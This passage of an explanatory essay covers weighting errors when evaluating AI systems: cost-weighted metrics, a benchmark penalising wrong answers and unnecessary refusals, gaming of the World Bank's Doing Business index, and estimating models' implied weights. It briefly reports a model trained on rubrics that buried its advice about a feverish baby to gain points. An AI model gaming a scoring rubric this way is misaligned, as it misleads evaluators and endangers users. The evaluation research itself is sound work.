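| Classifier | Missed cases | False alarms | Cost if both errors count equally | Cost if a missed case counts three times as much |
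|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate of the three | 72 | 61 | 133 | 277 |
| Flags nobody | 117 | 0 | 117 | 351 |

If missed cases and false alarms count equally, flagging nobody would be better than using the classifier. The classifier becomes the better choice once a missed case counts for more than about 1.4 false alarms.

Washton and Toma used the three-to-one ratio to train the classifier. They describe it as reflecting clinical importance, but selected it after trying ratios of 1, 2, 3 and 5 on validation data. A ratio that makes a classifier perform well may not match how much worse clinicians think a missed case is than a false alarm. They evaluated with composite scores that have adjustable weights, and their method includes asking experts for swing weights. When the weights favoured finding more cases, a version of the classifier with a tuned threshold scored highest, but its lead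 over the third classifier was within the margin of error.

A single ratio can't cover questions whose errors differ widely in seriousness. A wrong answer about a drug dose can kill someone, while a wrong answer to a practice algebra problem rarely matters. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own error penalty. A model should answer half of the questions and decline the other half, which contain incomplete or contradictory information. To set the penalties, they showed judge models four questions at a time and asked which would have the worst consequences if a model failed, and which the mildest. They then used a statistical model to turn these choices into a scale of penalties.

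A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, an unnecessary refusal loses 2, and a wrong answer loses the question's own cost, L. If p is the model's chance of being right on a question that it could answer, then answering is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p)L ≥ −2, or p ≥ (L − 2) / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 8, the model should answer if it is at least 67% sure, and a penalty of 20 raises that threshold to 86%.

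Weighting errors by how serious they are changed how some models compared. The next table shows results for three of the 20 models. Overall accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, and the utility score runs from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best.

| Model | Correct on questions it should answer | Correct refusals | Overall accuracy | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
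| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 76.8% | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 76.4% | 71.2% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 68.7% | 0.73 |

Lei and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5.6 Sol answered more questions correctly than Gemini 3.6 Flash but had a lower utility score. This doesn't depend on the error penalties, because Gemini also had higher overall accuracy when refusals were counted. The comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 is more informative. Haiku was right more often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol but had a lower utility score, probably because its mistakes were on questions with higher penalties.

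Lei and colleagues compared some of the judge models' choices with people's. But those choices only show which failures are worse, not how many correct answers would make up for one serious failure. The researchers set that number themselves through the way they converted the scale into penalties.

### Gaming a score and disputing its weights

Governments tried to raise their ranks in expert indices long before developers trained models on rubrics. The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked about 190 countries, and India's government aimed for the top 50. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. The index measured India only in Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in those two cities could improve its rank. Some of those reforms may have helped businesses, unlike the legal changes that a minister in another country described to Ravallion.

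The index ended because of data irregularities inside the Bank. The Bank paused publication in August 2020 after staff reported them, and its own review found that they affected four countries: China in the 2018 edition, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. In September 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the Bank to investigate, reported that China had been due to fall to 85th place but ranked 78th after staff, under pressure from senior leaders, changed its data on starting a business, legal rights in borrowing and paying taxes. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, denied acting improperly. The Bank discontinued the index on the day the report came out.

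There had also been a long dispute about what the index should reward. Trade unions objected that its criterion on employing workers gave countries better scores for weaker labour protection, and the Bank left that criterion out of the ranking from the 2011 edition onward. The disagreement was about weights rather than the data on any country's labour laws.

Someone who accepted all of the index's weights would still have good reason to reject China's 78th place, because the scores behind it were wrong. A legal change that raises a score without helping businesses also fails by the index's own aims, even if the data are accurate. Rubric training can fail in the same way. The model that buried its advice about the feverish baby gained points on one set of physician-written criteria but did worse on another.

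Choosing different weights is a reasonable response to a dispute about priorities, but it may not prevent gaming. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changing the weights did not stop the consensus score from falling, but changing how the criteria were combined made the fall smaller. Developers can look for gaming by testing a model on criteria kept out of training. That test can't settle whether careless drug advice deserves a penalty of 4 points or 8, and physicians could disagree about that even if no developer had trained a model on the rubric.

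## Measuring agreement across many sets of weights

A health ministry can't tell from a single correlation with a panel's index whether a chatbot's drug ratings fit the ministry's own priorities. Researchers can help by calculating the chatbot's agreement with the index under every set of weights that someone has good reason to use.

### How to make the comparison

The comparison should start with the scores on each criterion, because evidence can settle some disagreements about them. The researcher asks the system to score each item on one criterion at a time, then reports how closely its scores on each criterion match the experts'.

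Different scores can change a result even where different weights can't. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, used data in which four people compared pairs of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They predicted a person's overall preference only where one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. On the same 2,707 comparisons, 0.6% of predictions were wrong when they used the person's own judgements of the criteria, and 28.8% were wrong when they used the average judgements of the other three people.

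A system can also appear to agree on every criterion without distinguishing between them. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) tested language models on writing by language learners. When the models gave only overall scores, those scores correlated strongly with the experts' scores on individual criteria, because good writers tend to do well on all of them. Researchers should therefore check whether the system can identify each item's weakest criterion. Scoring each criterion in a separate request helps. In Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), this halved the effect of a general impression of an essay on its separate scores.

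The researcher then chooses a range of weights and says who defends it. Campello and colleagues cite European Commission guidance that index builders should justify weights with ethical, scientific or legal arguments. A range between the weights of two real groups is easier to justify than one made by adding and subtracting a round number.

People who can't state their weights can choose between options instead, and each choice rules out the weights that would have favored another option. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 people, using at most four choices from each. For two of them, no set of weights fitted all their choices.

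Next, the researcher recalculates agreement under each set of weights in the range. If the system has scored the criteria, the researcher can apply the same weights to its scores and the experts' to see how much the differences between them affect the overall results. If the system has also given overall ratings, comparing those with the index under each set of weights tests the system's priorities too. Researchers should publish the lowest agreement and the spread, because an average can hide very poor agreement under weights that some readers favor.

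Pairs that keep the same order under every set of weights in the range need to be counted separately. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked language models and people which of two patients should receive a kidney. When one patient was better on every attribute, nearly all the people agreed, and the models closely matched them. When the attributes conflicted, most models often chose the patient the majority of people rejected. A single agreement rate for both kinds of case would depend heavily on how many easy cases the researchers included.

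Differences in level also need their own figure. Sunkavalli had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Calibrating the models against human-marked essays removed this difference. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that changing the rating scale alone could shift a model's average bias by up to 0.93 points.

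The offset in an index also depends on the weights. If dₖ is how far the system's average score on criterion k exceeds the experts', and the same weights apply to both, then

offset in the index = Σ wₖdₖ

Suppose a chatbot scores harm to users 10 points too high and harm to others 6 points too low. With the British panel's weight of 46% on harm to users, its overall score is 0.46 × 10 − 0.54 × 6, or about 1 point, too high. With the German patients' weight of 74%, it is about 6 points too high.

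### The three leading drugs in the British ranking

Suppose System X ranks crack as the most harmful drug, then heroin, then alcohol. System Y ranks alcohol first, then crack, then heroin. Let u again be the weight on harm to users. With the British panel's part-scores converted to scores out of 100, as before, the index is

alcohol = 56.5u + 85.2(1 − u) = 85.2 − 28.7u

heroin = 73.9u + 38.9(1 − u) = 38.9 + 35.0u

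crack = 80.4u + 31.5(1 − u) = 31.5 + 48.9u

As calculated earlier, heroin and crack tie when u is 0.53, and alcohol and crack tie at 0.69. Alcohol and heroin tie at 46.3/63.7, or 0.73. The order of the drugs changes at each of these weights, and Kendall's tau changes with it.

| Weight on harm to users | Order in the index | Pairs on which X agrees | Tau for X | Tau for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 53% | Alcohol, heroin, crack | 0 of 3 | −1 | 0.33 |
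| 53% to 69% | Alcohol, crack, heroin | 1 of 3 | −0.33 | 1 |
| 69% to 73% | Crack, alcohol, heroin | 2 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Above 73% | Crack, heroin, alcohol | 3 of 3 | 1 | −0.33 |

A reader who saw only the −1 would conclude that System X had drug harm exactly backwards. The −0.33 would suggest that it did slightly worse than guessing, and the 0.33 that it had some idea of which drugs were more harmful. The 1 would look like perfect agreement with experts. System X's answer and the panel's scores for the drugs were the same each time.

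People have defended weights across almost this whole range. The British panel's 46% gives System X a tau of −1, and the German patients' 74% gives it a tau of 1. The European panel's 53% and the German physicians' 69% are almost exactly at points where two drugs swap places, so rounding in the part-scores could decide the result. Rounding also makes the last crossing uncertain, since alcohol and heroin could swap places anywhere from about 70% to 75%.

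For weights between 46% and 74%, System X's lowest tau is −1 and System Y's is −0.33. Y agrees better with the index below 69%, the two agree equally well from 69% to 73%, and X agrees better above 73%. But with only three drugs, a random ranking has a one in six chance of matching the index perfectly, so a proper test would need many more drugs.

None of these three pairs keeps its order throughout the range, but adding methamphetamine creates three more that do. Its part-scores were 32 for harm to users and about 1 for harm to others, so it scores below heroin and crack on both. It would overtake alcohol only if the weight on harm to users reached about 86%. If System X puts methamphetamine last, its tau at the British weights rises from −1 to (3 − 3)/6 = 0, although it still has the other three pairs in the wrong order. Counting robust and disputed pairs separately would show that it agreed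 with the index on all three robust pairs and on none of the disputed ones.

This example varies only how weight is split between harm to users and harm to others. A fuller test would also vary the 16 weights within those groups, and that would require every drug's score on every criterion.

### Estimating a system's own weights

Systems often don't state the weights behind their overall ratings. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol 400 comparisons in which each answer was better on some criteria, without saying which criteria mattered most. It picked a winner in 176 of them, and in 119 of those it gave no priority or weighting to justify the choice.

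Researchers can estimate the weights by regression. They regress the system's overall ratings, Y, on the criterion scores:

Y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ + e

Each coefficient shows how much the rating changes when one criterion rises by a point and the others stay the same. Dividing each coefficient by the sum of all the coefficients gives the implied weights. The criterion scores should be the ones the system itself gave, because otherwise a mistake in its scoring can look like an unusual weight.

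Psychologists have long studied human judges this way. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1955 study by Hammond in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of each patient's responses to an inkblot test. Regression showed how much each psychologist relied on each feature.

The method works well when a marker adds up points. *Autorubric* (2026) applied it to students' marks on four exam questions and recovered weights close to the intended 1 or 2 points per criterion. On three questions, the weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. On the fourth, they explained only 54%, partly because the markers gave some students full marks without ticking any criteria.

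### Why the estimates can be unreliable

Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment*, explains what determines a coefficient's standard error, which measures its uncertainty. With m items and n criteria,

SE(bₖ) = [SD(Y) / SD(xₖ)] × √[(1 − R²) / ((m − n − 1)(1 − Rₖ²))]

R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that the criteria explain, and Rₖ² is the share of criterion k's variation that the other criteria explain. The error is larger with fewer items, more criteria, or more closely correlated criteria. If deaths and hospital admissions correlate at 0.8, the errors on their coefficients are 1.67 times as large as they would be without the correlation.

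The British list had 20 drugs. Suppose a researcher standardises all the scores and the criteria explain 90% of the variation in a chatbot's ratings. If the regression uses two uncorrelated criteria, harm to users and harm to others, each coefficient's standard error is √(0.1/17), or 0.08. With all 16 criteria, m − n − 1 falls from 17 to 3. If the other criteria explain 80% of each one's variation, the standard error is √(0.1 / (3 × 0.2)), or 0.41. Sixteen equally weighted criteria would each have a coefficient below 0.25, so the researcher couldn't tell a criterion that affected the chatbot's ratings from one that didn't.

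Ignoring these errors has misled researchers. Beckstead describes a study of seven livestock judges who rated breeding pigs. When they rated 128 written descriptions, an average of 10.1 of the 11 criteria had statistically significant weights. When they made 16 ratings from photographs, the average was 0.9. The original researchers concluded that the judges used less information with photographs. But many criteria were more strongly related to the ratings made from photographs, and 16 ratings were too few for the test to detect these relationships.

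When criteria are correlated, some measures of their importance are less dependable than others. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* found that 14 judges' unstandardised coefficients did not change significantly when the correlations among the criteria changed, while other measures did. Researchers should therefore report unstandardised coefficients with their margins of error.

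### Invented items and forced choices

Researchers can avoid correlated criteria by inventing the items. The most thorough example for a language model is Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues' *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026). They created 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers, covering every combination of the chosen attributes, and paired each with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored all 172,800 pairs out of 10.

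A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in its scores. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, no reputation on the platform by 1.2, and clearly mismatched skills by 0.7. A female name made almost no difference on average. Like swing weights, these figures depend on the levels the researchers compared, such as one year of experience against the five the project required.

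The regression also allowed a separate effect for each daily rate, because the model penalised rates both above and below the client's budget. A single weight for price would have averaged those two penalties and could have come out near zero. The model's implied weights also depended on the task, with skills and social and demographic characteristics counting for more when it ranked candidates side by side than when it scored them one at a time. Hoffmann and colleagues haven't yet given the same profiles to human recruiters, so the study can't show whether recruiters' weights differ from the model's.

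Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, inferred weights from choices and did have human figures to compare them with. They gave three models 240 pairs of hotel rooms and asked them to choose one room from each pair for a user. Dividing an attribute's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the attribute's value in money, an exchange rate between the two. The next table compares these values, in Hong Kong dollars, with those that Masiero and colleagues estimated for hotel guests in 2015.

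| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |

All three models valued club access and free cancellation more than the guests did, and the view less. But these values weren't stable. Cutting the description of the club to a few words reduced its value for Llama from 1,874 to 864 dollars. Telling Gemini that the user was on a company-paid business trip raised the club's value from 849 to over 92,000 dollars. Several smaller models kept choosing whichever room came first, so their choices revealed no sensible weights.

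Choices can also show that a system gives a criterion little weight even when it can assess that criterion. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked who should get a kidney when only one patient had a history of harmful behaviour. Of the human participants, 67.6% chose the patient without that history. Models with reasoning switched on chose that patient 9.4% of the time, and other models did so 24.7% of the time. The models assessed how responsible the patients were, but most did not base the choice on this. Comparing responsibility scores alone would not have shown how little weight the models gave to responsibility when choosing.

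Some choices reveal only a limit on a weight. In the study by Dickerson and colleagues, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' drinking habits and health. In a weighted sum, age must then have more weight than drinking and health combined, so it has over half of the total, but the choices can't show how far over half.

A system's ratings may not follow any set of weights. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI judges' scores on each criterion explained as much as 74% of the variation in their own overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and as little as 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, even with formulas that allowed criteria to interact. Readers would learn almost nothing from estimated weights about how a judge like DeepSeek-R1-32B reached its verdicts.

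### The costs of using a range

Testing many weights takes more expert work than testing one index. Someone has to collect scores on every criterion, and more than one group has to provide weights if the range is to reflect real disagreement. Eliciting the weights needn't take long, since Pan and colleagues used only 180 choices for their 80 people. But in cases that had no clear winner until the elicited weights were applied, the results contradicted people's own overall preferences 15% of the time.

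The results are also harder to summarise. A buyer who asks whether System X or System Y is better will learn that the answer depends on the weight given to harm to users. Researchers can help by separating the conclusions that hold under all the tested weights from those that don't. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) did this for a benchmark of how well language models imitate survey respondents. Simple statistical models fitted to the same respondents beat every language model under all the weights tested. The order of the language models was much less stable, and one alternative set of weights produced a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.50.

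The range of weights is also a choice, and it affects how many comparisons are settled. Pan and colleagues studied 30,425 comparisons in which people judged AI models on four criteria and then named an overall winner. In 78% of them, one model was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Allowing each weight to vary only between 0.20 and 0.40 settled another 756 comparisons. A wider range that also allowed a heavy weight on safety settled only 518 of those 756, because in the other 238 the model that won on three criteria lost on safety.

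### The case for one published index

If two teams test different chatbots against a single index, such as the 2010 British ranking, readers can compare the results, provided the teams use the same drugs and statistic. But if each team chooses its own range of weights, a difference between their results may come from the ranges rather than the chatbots.

A fixed target also makes it easier to see when a system has changed. Sunkavalli found that new versions of models marked the same essays up to 133 points differently from the versions they replaced. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes. If the marking standard had changed at the same time, it would have been hard to tell which change had moved the scores.

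The strongest reason to fix the index in advance is to stop researchers from choosing weights after they see the results. Otherwise, the developer of System X could publish its tau of 1 with the German patients' weight and leave out its tau of −1 with the British panel's. Sunkavalli registered the study's hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, then reported that two of the predicted effects had not appeared.

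But fixing an index in advance doesn't make its weights suitable for every purpose. Nutt and colleagues warn that weights chosen for one context may not suit a decision in another. A developer can also choose a favorable index before the test begins if its weights are already public.

Researchers can keep the benefits of a fixed index by naming one as the main reference and registering a range of weights alongside it before the test. Similarly, *Plausible but Not Valid* publishes default weights that users can replace with their own. For System X, researchers would then report a tau of −1 with the British index as the main result, along with the range of tau across the registered weights, from −1 to 1.
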